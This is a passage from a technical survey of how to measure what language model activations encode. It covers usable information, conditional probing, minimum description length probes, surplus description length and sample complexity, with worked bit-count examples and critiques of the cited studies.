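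Pimentel and Cotterell found something similar with real probes, which they trained on 50 different amounts of data, from a single example to a whole dataset, in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. On English dependency labels, the activations of BERT and two of its variants, RoBERTa and ALBERT, had negative information when examples were scarce, while the simpler fastText vectors already had positive information. Pimentel and Cotterell attribute this to the probes overfitting the longer lists of activations. With more data, ALBERT overtook fastText. On English parts of speech, even random word vectors came close to fastText, as the data-processing argument predicts, but only with far more examples.

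Of the measures so far, this one best matches the idea of measuring knowledge by how little a probe must learn, but its result depends on the observer's prior, especially when there are few examples. Pimentel and Cotterell could not calculate the exact posterior over a neural probe's weights, so they used only the most probable weights. Their curves are therefore close to the learning curves of ordinary probes, and an observer who averaged over all plausible weights might have overfitted less.

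### Counting only what the baseline lacks

Any comparison with a baseline has a separate problem. A layer might encode a word's part of speech only when the word alone doesn't settle it. Since most words are unambiguous, that layer would score worse than a list of word vectors. A researcher who subtracted the word vectors' score from the layer's would get a negative estimate of the layer's information, even though the layer encodes something the word vectors don't.

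Hewitt and colleagues' solution, conditional probing, uses two probes. The first receives the baseline vector joined to the layer's activations, and the second receives the baseline vector joined to zeros. The difference between their losses estimates how much usable information the layer adds to the baseline, so the layer is not penalized for lacking information the baseline already provides.

They used this to revisit the part-of-speech results for ELMo. Under ordinary subtraction, the first layer added 0.20 bits to the word vectors and the second added 0.16. Under conditional probing, they added 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the apparent decline therefore came from the second layer losing information that the word vectors already had. In RoBERTa, ordinary probing suggested that part-of-speech information faded in the later layers, but the part that depended on context persisted into much deeper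 layers. For names and for the sentiment of film reviews, conditioning did not change the pattern across layers.

### Which version do researchers use now?

Recent studies of language models often measure usable information, usually with a predictor that suits their purpose. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement*, used the logit lens, which applies the model's own final readout to the activations of every layer and needs no probe training. They gave Llama, Mistral and Gemma models a text that contained the answer to a question, and in the Llama models the answer was generally more readable in the middle layers than at the end. When they amplified the activations of one well-chosen layer, Llama 2 7B's score rose from 54.3 to 75.0, which is some evidence that the model had been losing an answer it had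 already computed. However, usable information is defined by the best predictor in a family, and the logit lens is a single fixed predictor, so it can miss information that a trained linear probe would find.

Other researchers apply the measure to individual questions and inputs. *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency* (2024) adds up usable information across all layers to flag questions that can't be answered from a given text. This works better than using any single layer. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single examples. Its value is negative when a model would predict better by ignoring the input.

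Some recent papers still use mutual information. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) derives a minimum error rate for a reasoning model from the mutual information between its activations and the right answer. Taken literally, the bound seems uninformative, because if a question determines its answer and the activations determine the question, the activations contain all the information about the answer before the reasoning starts. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by first compressing the activations into short codes, which need not preserve the whole input. It relies on the mutual information between codes because its probes gave inconclusive results.

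Mao and colleagues say that training can increase the usable information in activations while leaving the mutual information between activations and answers almost unchanged. They define a dormant ability in these terms, and measure it by how much the model improves with further training.

A newer proposal again accounts for how much learning is needed. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same puzzle about processing and information. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, reached superhuman strength using only the rules and its own practice games, and classical theory has trouble explaining where the information in its weights came from. The paper defines epiplexity as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from a dataset. Epiplexity is designed to compare datasets, so it does not directly measure what a model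 already knows. But its simplest estimate is the area between a network's training loss curve and its final loss, which is the number of extra bits needed to encode the data while the network is still learning.

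## How does the number of examples become a score in bits?

Usable information doesn't account for how many examples a probe needs, and Bayesian mutual information has a different value for every amount of data. Voita and Titov's method, minimum description length (MDL) probing, gives a single score by adding up a probe's losses while it learns. The name comes from a principle Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) summarizes it as the claim that the shortest description of a dataset provides its best explanation.

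### A sender with the labels, a receiver with the activations

Voita and Titov imagine two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has a list of activations and the label for each. Bob has the same activations in the same order but no labels, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible.

Alice could ignore the activations and send each label in log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels, so n labels take n log₂ K bits. This is called the uniform code. For yes/no labels, it uses 1 bit per label.

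She could do better if Bob already had the same trained probe, because a label to which the probe gives probability p then costs −log₂ p bits. Kraft's inequality, which *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) reviews, guarantees that a code with these lengths exists, give or take a bit for rounding. The labels would therefore cost

L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the i-th list of activations and yᵢ its label. This sum is the probe's total cross-entropy loss. If the probe gave every correct label a probability of 0.9, then 160 yes/no labels would cost about 24 bits instead of 160.

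But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, and Alice trained it on the labels he is waiting for. With enough weights, it could have memorized them all, and then the sum would be close to zero. A fair total has to include the bits needed to get the probe to Bob. Agreeing on a type of probe is not enough, because a family of distributions, such as all linear probes, does not determine a code. Voita and Titov include these bits in two ways, with the online code and the variational code. In both cases, the researcher only calculates how long the message would be, without sending it.

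### The online code

For the online code, which Rissanen proposed in 1984, Alice and Bob agree in advance on the probe's design, its random starting weights, the training procedure and the points at which to divide the list of labels into blocks. They then proceed as follows:

1. Alice sends the first block with the uniform code.
2. Alice and Bob each train a probe on that block. They start from the same weights and follow the same procedure, so they end up with identical probes.
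3. Alice encodes the second block with her probe's probabilities, and Bob decodes it with his.
4. Both retrain on all the labels sent so far, Alice encodes the next block, and they continue until the list ends.

Bob never receives the weights, because he can work them out for himself. The total is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations)

where tᵢ is the position at which block i ends, θᵢ stands for the probe's weights after training on the first tᵢ labels, and the sum runs over all blocks after the first. The probe always predicts a label before training on it, so memorizing old labels saves nothing unless it helps with new ones. Grünwald and Roos compare the procedure to cross-validation, with the difference that the test data always come later in the list than the training data.

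Suppose Alice has 160 yes/no labels and sends them in blocks that end at the 10th, 20th, 40th, 80th and 160th labels. She can use either of two representations, A or B.

| Labels | Bits per label with A | Cost with A | Bits per label with B | Cost with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1.0 | 10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 11–20 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 21–40 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.7 | 14 |
| 41–80 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | 16 |
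| 81–160 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.1 | 8 |
| Total | | **30** | | **57** |

Both probes end at 0.1 bits per label, so the last block alone shows no difference between them. The 27-bit gap comes entirely from labels 11 to 80, when the probe on A had already learned the pattern and the probe on B was still learning it.

Each block's code length is its number of labels times the average loss per label, so the online code is the area under the learning curve when the curve is drawn in steps. In an idealized case, a probe would guess at 1 bit per label until it had seen n examples and then predict every later label with certainty, giving an online code of n bits, one for each example. The imaginary models that needed 10 and 10,000 statements would score 10 and 10,000 bits if their probes learned this way. Real probes improve gradually and keep making mistakes, so the score combines the speed of learning with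 the loss that remains afterwards.

Voita and Titov suggest separating the two by subtracting the fully trained probe's loss on the same labels and attributing the remainder to learning the probe. If the final probes in the example needed 0.1 bits for each of the 160 labels, or 16 bits in all, the remainder would be 14 bits with A and 41 with B. This remainder is the "effort" in the online code, and it depends on how much data the probe needs. One weakness of the subtraction is that a probe that has memorized its training labels has almost no loss on them. Donoway and colleagues' later measure, excess description length, uses new labels instead.

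Papers report the result in several units:

| Unit | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Online code | 30 bits | 57 bits |
| Bits per label | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Compression (uniform code ÷ online code) | 5.3 | 2.8 |
| Space saving (1 − online code ÷ uniform code) | 81% | 64% |

The last two measures correct for the number of labels, but they use the uniform code as a baseline, which overstates how well any probe does when one label is much more common than the others. If nine in ten statements are true, a probe that ignores the activations and learns only this proportion needs about 0.47 bits per label. Its compression is 2.1, although it has extracted nothing from the model.

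### The variational code

Alice could instead send Bob the trained probe and then the labels, encoded with that probe. This is the two-part code from Rissanen's first version of the theory. Sending every weight of a neural network in full would take far more bits than it saves. Even a linear probe with 4,000 weights, at 16 bits each, takes 64,000 bits to send and could save at most 160 bits in the example.

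The variational code reduces this cost by describing each weight only as precisely as the labels require. The trained probe has a distribution β over the possible values of its weights, rather than one exact value for each. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on another distribution α, which describes the weights before any training. The code length is

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E[ Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) ]

where the average E is over weights θ drawn from β. The first term is the cost of the weights and the second is the cost of the labels.

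Suppose that, under α, a weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1. If any value within a range of width 0.5 predicts the labels about equally well, β can cover that range, and encoding the weight takes log₂(2 ÷ 0.5) = 2 bits. If the value has to fall within a range 1,024 times narrower than the one from −1 to 1, encoding it takes 10 bits. A weight that doesn't affect how well the labels are predicted can keep its distribution under α, and encoding it takes 0 bits.

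Training minimizes the sum of the two terms, so it makes a weight precise only where the precision saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the description of the weights. Voita and Titov used a version that also removes hidden units that save fewer bits than they add. "Effort" in the variational code is therefore the size of the probe, measured by the information in its weights rather than the number of weights.

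Those two ways of measuring size give very different results. Grünwald and Roos give a standard approximation for well-behaved statistical models, in which learning k adjustable numbers from n examples adds about (k/2) log₂ n bits, plus a constant, to the loss of the best fit in hindsight. For a coin of unknown bias, k is 1, and 160 tosses give about 3.7 bits. For a linear probe with 4,000 weights, the formula gives 14,600 bits, more than ninety times the length of the labels under a uniform code. The approximation assumes many more examples than weights, so it does not apply here, but the figure still shows that if a probe has a 30-bit code, the labels must have determined only a few combinations of its weights rather than each weight separately.

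Voita and Titov argue that doing well with little data and doing well with a small probe reflect the same property, which they call the strength of the regularity in the data. The online and variational codes gave similar results in their experiments. But they note that Blier and Ollivier had found variational codes to be much longer than online codes on two image datasets, which they suspect was due to the particular variational method used. So a researcher cannot assume that the two measures of effort will always agree. The online code is easier to use, because it only requires training an ordinary probe several times.

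### What ten labels can settle

The codes give a low score in bits when a probe needs few examples. A counting argument shows why a low score is informative about the model.

A given set of ten statements can be labeled yes or no in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, so a learner that picks one rule after seeing the labels can reach at most 1,024 different rules, whatever its method. If a million rules were equally likely at the start, it would pick the right one about once in a thousand attempts at best. In general, k yes/no labels can on average identify one of about 2ᵏ equally likely rules.

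A linear probe with several thousand weights can usually reproduce any of the 2¹⁶⁰ ways to label 160 statements "true" or "false". After ten labels, 2¹⁵⁰ of these labelings still fit. If the probe nevertheless gets the other 150 statements right, the activations and the learner's built-in biases, such as a tendency towards small weights, must have narrowed the choice to about a thousand rules before training began.

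*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) expresses such preferences as description lengths. At most 2ᵏ rules can have a description of k bits or fewer, so a learner cannot treat every rule as simple. If the right rule has a k-bit description and the learner always picks the shortest rule that fits the data, on the order of k/ε examples are enough to reduce its error rate to ε. For a 10-bit rule and an error rate of 10%, that is on the order of 100 examples. Identifying one of a thousand equally likely rules exactly takes at least ten labels, and a simple learner may need many more to be reasonably accurate.

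Grünwald and Roos call the corresponding part of MDL theory a "luckiness function". It determines what kind of data a learner will do well on with a small sample, and the researcher may choose it for convenience, without believing that the data are of that kind. A small example count therefore always depends on both the activations and the probe.

The same counting explains why a large probe cannot produce a short code by memorizing. A code can give lengths of 30 bits or less to at most 2³⁰ of the 2¹⁶⁰ possible label sequences. If coin tosses had decided the labels, the chance of an online code as short as A's would have been at most 2⁻¹³⁰, however many weights the probe had.

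### Codes for ELMo in 2020

Voita and Titov first tested their method on Hewitt and Liang's data for ELMo. The data has about 950,000 words labeled with 45 parts of speech, and a control task gives every distinct word a random tag. The first block contained 0.1% of the words, and each later block roughly doubled the amount sent so far. The table shows results for a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. A kilobit (kbit) is 1,000 bits, and the uniform code would need about 5,100 kbit.

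| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbits | 302 kbits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbits | 515 kbits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbits | 717 kbits |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags, but it needed 75% more bits to learn them. The variational code also showed that the random tags were harder to learn. Each of the probe's two hidden layers started with 1,000 units. Training kept 33 and 49 of them for the real tags, compared with 214 and 137 for the random ones.

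Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe settings, using one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units each. On layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real tags in eight of the ten settings, which they count as wrong answers. The online code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

Accuracy correctly reflected how well a probe could eventually predict each kind of tag, since layer 0 lacks the context that the real tags partly depend on. But a claim about latent knowledge depends on how easily a probe could learn the tags, and code length is the better guide to that.

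Voita and Titov describe their results as stable across settings, and the online code for the real tags on layer 0 did stay between 163 and 173 kbits. But the code for the random tags ranged from 275 to 438 kbits and was longest for the smallest probes. The size of the gap therefore depended on the probe, though the real tags always had the shorter code.

The codes also separated layers 1 and 2 more reliably than accuracy did. With one random seed, accuracy was 97.48% on layer 1 and 97.31% on layer 2. With another, layer 2 was higher, at 97.48% to layer 1's 97.38%. Across five seeds, the code was clearly shorter on layer 1.

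By contrast, layer 2 had scored higher on Hewitt and Liang's selectivity. Both methods are supposed to correct accuracy for memorization, yet they rank the layers differently. The code lengths suggest that this is because layer 2 was harder to learn from on both tasks, but especially on the random tags. Selectivity subtracts performance on the random tags, so the extra difficulty raises layer 2's score. A layer can therefore gain selectivity by making it harder to tell which word it represents, without making parts of speech any easier to extract.

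### Trained and random networks

In a second experiment, Voita and Titov used seven tasks to compare ELMo with a copy in which random matrices replaced all the weights above layer 0. The copy kept ELMo's trained word vectors, so it was only partly untrained. The table gives layer 1's accuracy and online code length, and the ratios of the random copy's error rate and code length to ELMo's.

| Task | Accuracy, trained / random | Online code in kbits, trained / random | Error rate ratio | Code length ratio |
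|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.8 / 95.7 | 192 / 294 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Types of phrase | 86.4 / 77.6 | 570 / 1,081 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Grammatical relations | 94.0 / 90.3 | 74 / 106 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Types of name | 95.0 / 93.5 | 27 / 35 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Semantic roles (who did what) | 91.9 / 84.4 | 212 / 365 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Coreference (same person or thing) | 92.9 / 90.7 | 51 / 65 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
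| Relations between things | 75.2 / 69.1 | 8.8 / 11.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Voita and Titov conclude that code length shows a large difference between trained and random networks, while accuracy alone doesn't reflect what a representation encodes. Their figures for these networks support this less well than the control task did. On parts of speech, the random network made twice as many errors as the trained one, though their accuracies differed by only 2.1 points. Across the seven tasks, the random network's error rate was 1.2 to 2.0 times as high as the trained network's, and its code was 1.3 to 1.9 times as long. Error rate and code length therefore separate the networks about equally well.

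The choice of unit affects another of their conclusions, that context helped the random copy at most half as much as it helped the trained network. For parts of speech, the online code was 462 kbits with the word vectors alone, 294 with the random copy and 192 with the trained network, so the random copy achieved 62% of the trained network's saving in bits. Its gain was less than half as large only in compression, where the scores were 24.5, 38.5 and 58.8.

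On coreference, the two codes gave opposite results. The variational code was slightly longer for layer 2 of the trained network than for the same layer of the random copy (56.8 against 54.3 kbits), while the online code was clearly shorter (55 against 65 kbits). Two estimates of the same quantity can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether training a layer helped, at least on a task where the differences are small.

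### What researchers use MDL probes for

Other researchers soon used compression to compare layers and models. In *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) applied it to BERT and two related models, XLNet and ELECTRA. An earlier method trained one probe on a weighted mixture of all the layers and compared the layers by their weights. Fayyaz and colleagues found that XLNet's activations vary greatly in size from layer to layer, so a large weight may only compensate for small activations. They trained a separate MDL probe for each layer and found that linguistic information was concentrated in earlier layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in deeper layers in ELECTRA.

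In 2025 and 2026, researchers still mostly used MDL probes to locate a property inside a model, often a small one. In *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models*, Astrach and Pinter (2025) studied networks that learn to inflect words (turning "hug" into "hugged", for example) in seven languages. They probed for features of speech sounds, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate. Vowel harmony, a rule in languages such as Turkish that makes the vowels of a word share a feature, was easy to extract from activations that reflect the whole word but did not stand out in the vectors for individual sounds. A network that had learned only to copy words encoded the features of individual sounds at least as well as the inflecting network, so these features need not have come from learning grammar.

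With shuffled labels, all of Astrach and Pinter's compression scores were below 1, meaning that the online code was longer than the uniform code, as the counting argument predicts. However, they gave rare labels extra weight in the loss, so their totals are not strictly message lengths. The scores can still rank features, but a compression of 2 would not mean that Alice could halve the number of bits.

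Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, applied online codes to a small version of Chronos-Bolt, an Amazon model that forecasts series of measurements over time. They gave it pure waves with frequencies between 2 and 250 Hz and trained probes to decide which band a wave belonged to. They report that the internal layers preserved information about frequency. They kept updating one probe and mixed in older examples rather than retraining from scratch after every block, so computing the online code takes much less work.

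Pagani and colleagues also searched 100 probe settings for the shortest code. In principle, Alice would then need up to log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 extra bits to tell Bob which setting she chose. These bits are negligible for a dataset with thousands of labels, but in the 160-label example they would be a quarter of the gap between A and B. A researcher with few labels should therefore fix the settings in advance or include these bits in the score.

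*PolyPythias* (2025) used MDL probes to check whether a result depends on the random seed of a training run. In fifty runs of a family of language models, information about seven linguistic properties developed similarly regardless of seed, and larger models scored higher. The probes were trained to minimize a description length, but the paper measured information content by their F1 score, which is related to accuracy, so the higher scores don't by themselves show that larger models give shorter code lengths.

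An MDL probe can take inputs other than activations. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) tested methods that highlight the words behind a model's answer. They gave a probe the importance scores of the five top-ranked words and had it predict whether the model had answered from a supplied passage or from memory. They used online codes alongside an estimate of mutual information because that estimate tends to overfit. The two measures showed similar trends. When the passage contradicted the model's memory, the best method's scores typically removed about 20% of the uncertainty about the source of the answer, while those of two widely used methods removed about 9%.

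The recent use closest to latent knowledge concerns gender bias, where a model's outputs can change while the information behind them stays in its activations. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, probed BERT and similar models for the gender of the person in a biography. Their formula for compression inverts the ratio, but they treat higher scores as easier extraction, as in the usual definition. In the last layer of the larger BERT, compression was 23.08. It fell to 11.98 when the model's original training used text with gendered words replaced, but only to 20.34 when the same method was applied after the original training.

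Zakizadeh and Pilehvar take the drop to 11.98 as confirming that the method suppresses gender information. The effect looks much smaller in bits. With two genders, the uniform code uses 1 bit per label, so the online code rose from 0.04 to 0.08 bits per label. Gender remained very easy to extract, since the online code was still about 92% shorter than the uniform code.

They also found a case in which outputs and activations moved in opposite directions. Training the smaller BERT further with more dropout slightly improved its score on one test of biased outputs, while compression in its last layer rose from 23.47 to 24.63. In bits per label the change is only about 0.002, too small to show that gender had become meaningfully easier to extract. But gender had certainly not become harder to extract, and an evaluator who looked only at the improved output score would have missed that.

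## How far does the result depend on the tester's data and choices?

An online code adds up a probe's losses over a fixed number of labels, so the score depends on how many labels the researcher had. Adding labels can change which of two representations scores better. Whitney and colleagues explain this with a learning curve, which plots the probe's expected loss on new examples, L(n), against the number of labelled training examples, n. L(n) is averaged over random training sets of size n. Each of the main measures corresponds to a different part of the curve.

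| Measure | Part of the curve | What the tester fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy or loss of a probe | Vertical slice: the height at n | n |
| Mutual information | The height at the far end, as n grows without limit, for a probe that can express any rule | Nothing |
| Online code (MDL) | The area under the curve up to n | n |
| ε sample complexity | Horizontal slice: the n at which the curve falls to height ε | ε |
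| Surplus description length (SDL) | The area under the curve and above height ε | ε |

Whitney and colleagues proposed the last two measures. The tester first chooses a tolerance ε, the loss at which the task counts as learned. Then

ε sample complexity = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε

SDL = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε), summed over i = 1, 2, 3, …

SDL is the number of extra bits Alice would send while her probe is learning, compared with someone whose probe had loss ε from the start.

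In the example of 160 yes/no labels, the probe on A had a loss of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 bits after 10, 20, 40 and 80 examples, and the probe on B had a loss of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. With ε = 0.1 bits, the sample complexity is 40 examples for A and 80 for B. Before the 10th label both probes pay 1 bit per label, which is 0.9 above the tolerance, so the SDLs are

A: 10 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.1 = 14 bits

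B: 10 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.3 = 41 bits

If the researcher collected another 160 labels and both probes' loss stayed at 0.1 bits per label, the online codes would grow from 30 and 57 bits to 46 and 73, and A and B would look more alike. The SDLs would stay at 14 and 41.

Donoway and colleagues object that SDL requires knowing the best achievable loss and having practically unlimited data. Their own measure, excess description length, requires neither. But a tester needs to know the best achievable loss only to set ε equal to it, and can choose a higher tolerance instead. If no probe can reach a loss as low as ε, both the sample complexity and the SDL are infinite.

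### A noisy copy of the label against the raw input

Whitney and colleagues constructed an example in which which representation is better depends on the amount of data. Each input is a list of d random bits, and its label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in a secret set of positions are 1. One representation is a copy of the label, flipped with probability α, and the other is the raw input.

Suppose d is 100 and α is 10%. A probe on the noisy copy can simply repeat the copy, so it reaches 90% accuracy almost immediately and never improves. On the raw input, each labelled example gives one equation about which positions the rule uses. A learner with 100 independent equations can solve them by Gaussian elimination and then predict every label correctly, and 110 random examples will include 100 independent equations more than 99.9% of the time. The noisy copy is therefore far better than the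 raw input with 50 examples, but worse with 200.

The raw input beats the noisy copy on accuracy before it has the shorter online code. Each label takes about 0.47 bits to encode from the noisy copy, however many labels came before, while learning the rule from the raw input adds about 100 bits once. The raw input therefore has the shorter code only after a little more than 200 labels.

Setting a tolerance ε doesn't remove this dependence, but it requires the tester to state what counts as learning the task. At ε = 0.5 bits, a probe needs a few examples on the noisy copy and about 100 on the raw input. At ε = 0.4 bits, it still needs about 100 on the raw input, but no number of examples is enough on the noisy copy.

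The strict tolerance gives an odd result if the aim is to measure latent knowledge. Activations that encode a rough but direct guess at whether a statement is true would behave like the noisy copy, and activations that encode all the evidence but no conclusion would behave like the raw input. A tester who demands near-perfect predictions would therefore credit more knowledge to the activations that encode no conclusion. The result also relies on a learner that uses Gaussian elimination, since no linear probe can represent the parity of two or more bits.

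### Reversals on real data

In 2020, Whitney and colleagues found similar reversals in two experiments. The first used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and compared the raw pixels, an autoencoder that compresses each digit to eight numbers, and the last hidden layer of a small network trained on photographs. Losses and code lengths are in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), and ε is 0.1.

| Representation | Loss, 60 examples | Loss, 31,936 examples | Online code, 60 examples | Online code, 31,936 examples | ε sample complexity |
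|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph network | 0.88 | 0.05 | 123 | 2,165 | 3,395 |
| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 147 | 5,002 | 31,936 |
| Autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.13 | 94 | 4,898 | more than 31,936 |

With 60 examples, the autoencoder is best by both loss and code length, but with 31,936 the photograph network is. At the larger size, the autoencoder has a higher loss than the raw pixels but a slightly shorter code, because code length is the area under the loss curve, which includes the autoencoder's early lead. With 60 examples, no representation reached the tolerance, so Whitney and colleagues' measures gave "more than 60" for all three and did not rank them.

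In the second experiment, the part-of-speech comparison of ELMo's layers, the rankings by loss and by code length both changed with the amount of data. With 461 examples, layer 0's online code was 12% shorter than layer 1's, even though their losses were almost the same. With 474,838 examples, layer 1's code was 43% shorter than layer 0's. At a tolerance of 0.1, the sample complexity was 237,967 for layer 1 and 474,838 for layer 2, and layer 0 never reached the tolerance.

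These counts are less precise than they look, because Whitney and colleagues tested only certain dataset sizes and reported the first at which the loss was low enough. On MNIST, each size was about 1.57 times the one before, so the true count for the photograph network, reported as 3,395, is somewhere between about 2,170 and 3,395.

Fixing the number of examples, n, can be better than fixing ε. For example, the loss at n = 50 directly measures what someone with 50 examples could extract from a model. Whitney and colleagues accept fixing n when only a fixed set of data will ever be available.

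### Tolerance, probe, order and seed

The tolerance, ε, affects both the sample counts and the apparent gap between models. In the 160-label example, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.2 bits lowers A's sample complexity from 40 to 20 and leaves B's at 80, so B needs four times as many examples as A instead of twice as many. The SDLs become 10 and 33 bits, and their ratio rises only from 2.9 to 3.3. SDL is less sensitive here because it uses the whole curve above the tolerance, whereas sample complexity depends only on where the curve crosses it. For research benchmarks, Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its loss as ε. For a practical system, they suggest basing ε on the system's requirements, such as 80% accuracy.

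L(n) also depends on the learning algorithm, including the type of probe. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings, and in all of them ELMo's layer 1 had a shorter online code for the real parts of speech than layer 2 (87 to 96 kbits, compared with 107 to 116). But none of the ten was a linear probe, which might have ranked the layers differently.

Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023), in *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*, train several types of probe at once instead of choosing one. They combine the probes' predictions for each new label, giving more weight to the probes that have predicted well. The combination can switch from one probe to another as the data grow, because a simple probe often does best with few examples and a larger one does best with more. A mixture based on the assumption that one probe was right throughout gave clearly longer codes on their image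 models.

By the cited bound, switching once among four probes adds at most 2 log₂ 4 + log₂ 160 ≈ 11 bits to the code length for 160 labels. That is negligible for a large dataset but more than a third of A's 30-bit code. The tester still has to choose which probes to include.

The length of an online code depends on the order of the examples, because the order determines which labels the probe has seen when it predicts the next one. The length can vary a lot on small datasets, so Whitney and colleagues average over random samples. They used eight samples at each training set size on MNIST and four on ELMo, each with a new subset of the data and new starting weights for the probe. For a loss between 0 and 1, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their mathematical guarantee requires about 1,200 independent training sets at each size, with one test example for each, in one round of their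 search procedure. This is a worst-case figure, and a large test set makes the estimates much steadier.

But even eight draws can leave a count very uncertain. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) fitted curves to the scores of probes for monitoring language models, using eight draws for most training-set sizes. For a third of the non-flat curves, the 95% interval for the half-gain size (the number of examples that gives half of the eventual improvement) spanned more than a factor of ten.

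Whitney and colleagues' estimates assume that more data never makes a probe worse on average. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) tested this assumption in *LCDB 1.1* for many learning algorithms on 72 datasets, and 11% of the learning curves got significantly worse at some point. The share of curves with either a rise in error or an irregular shape was 5.3% for logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe. False alarms alone could produce about that rate. The share was 28% for small neural networks and 38% for linear discriminant analysis, another way to fit a linear classifier, whose error peaks when the number of examples is close to the number of features. For a probe that reads 4,000 activations, that peak would come at around 4,000 examples. The datasets were tables of ordinary measurements, so the rates for activations may differ.

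A mismatch between training and test data can also make a probe perform worse as training examples are added. Checkervarty trained probes to detect whether a reply follows the user's instruction, using conversations that Llama 3.3 70B had written from a general description of the task. The mean AUROC on other conversations fell from 0.778 with 80 examples to 0.712 with 590. The probes may have been learning the style of the generated conversations. A tester who stopped at the first size that met a target of 0.75 would have reported that 80 or fewer examples were enough, even though the probes missed that target with 590.

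### Labels spent on tuning

A paper can report that a probe needed ten examples even though the testers used hundreds of other labels to choose its layer, its settings or when to stop training. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) examined this problem for prompts and fine-tuning in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*. They use "tuned few-shot learning" for methods that train on a few examples but make such choices with a large labelled set, and "true few-shot learning" for methods that use only the few examples for both training and these choices.

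"True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models" tested nine models, with between 82 million and 175 billion weights, on 41 types of fact, such as people's birthplaces. For each type, the models were given five worked examples, and there were about 12 candidate prompts. The paper chose a prompt using only the five examples, either by cross-validation (predicting each example from the other four) or by an online code, and averaged over all 120 possible orders of the examples. The chosen prompts were 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the best prompt, as judged on held-out labels, and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. For most of the models, the chosen prompt beat a random one only about 55% of the time, and having up to 40 examples did not clearly help.

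Choosing training settings was no easier. Perez and colleagues fine-tuned a model with a method called ADAPET on 32 examples per task. It averaged 77.2 across eight tasks with the best settings and 73.9 with average ones. Settings chosen by an online code gave 73.4, and those chosen by cross-validation gave 73.0. With either way of choosing settings, ADAPET lost its lead over two earlier methods. A preliminary analysis suggested that reliably beating average settings would take several thousand examples. Even "zero-shot" results can depend on labels. CLIP, an image model, needs no training examples for a new task, but its developers tuned its ImageNet prompts on that dataset's 1.28 million labelled images.

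The models in these experiments are old, and the size of the effect may be quite different for current ones. Probes have the same accounting problem. Checkervarty trained probes on as few as 10 conversations, but used another 290 to 1,908 labelled conversations, depending on the concept, to decide when to stop training. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) looked for signs that a model can tell a test from real use. It built a probe from each of six datasets at each of 80 layers, 480 in all, and used another labelled dataset to select the best layer for each of the six.

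As with a search over probe settings, there is a limit to how much information these choices can add to the probe. Choosing the best of 80 layers can pass on at most log₂ 80 ≈ 6.3 bits from the labels that guided the choice, and choosing when to stop among 200 passes through the training data can pass on at most log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits. Ten yes/no training labels provide at most 10 bits. The real amounts are probably smaller for the two choices, since neighbouring layers and neighbouring stopping points give similar probes. But a tester who reports only the ten training labels could be leaving out much of the information that went into the probe.

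A tester who uses a tiny validation set to choose the layer may also pick one that did well by luck. If 80 probes were all guessing independently, there would be a 58% chance that at least one got nine or more out of ten validation examples right.

Some recent papers handle this more carefully. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, fixed the probe settings for their main results and used no validation set, because someone with only a few examples of misbehaviour could not spare any for validation. They did tune the settings in a supplementary experiment, and they state that the plotted counts exclude the labels used for tuning. Even in the main results, they relied on an earlier study's finding that layer 20 worked best to choose which layer of one model to probe. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026)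 acknowledges that its choice of layer was not fully separate from the test data, so it presents its probe results as evidence that emotion labels are linearly recoverable, not as an unbiased estimate of the best layer.

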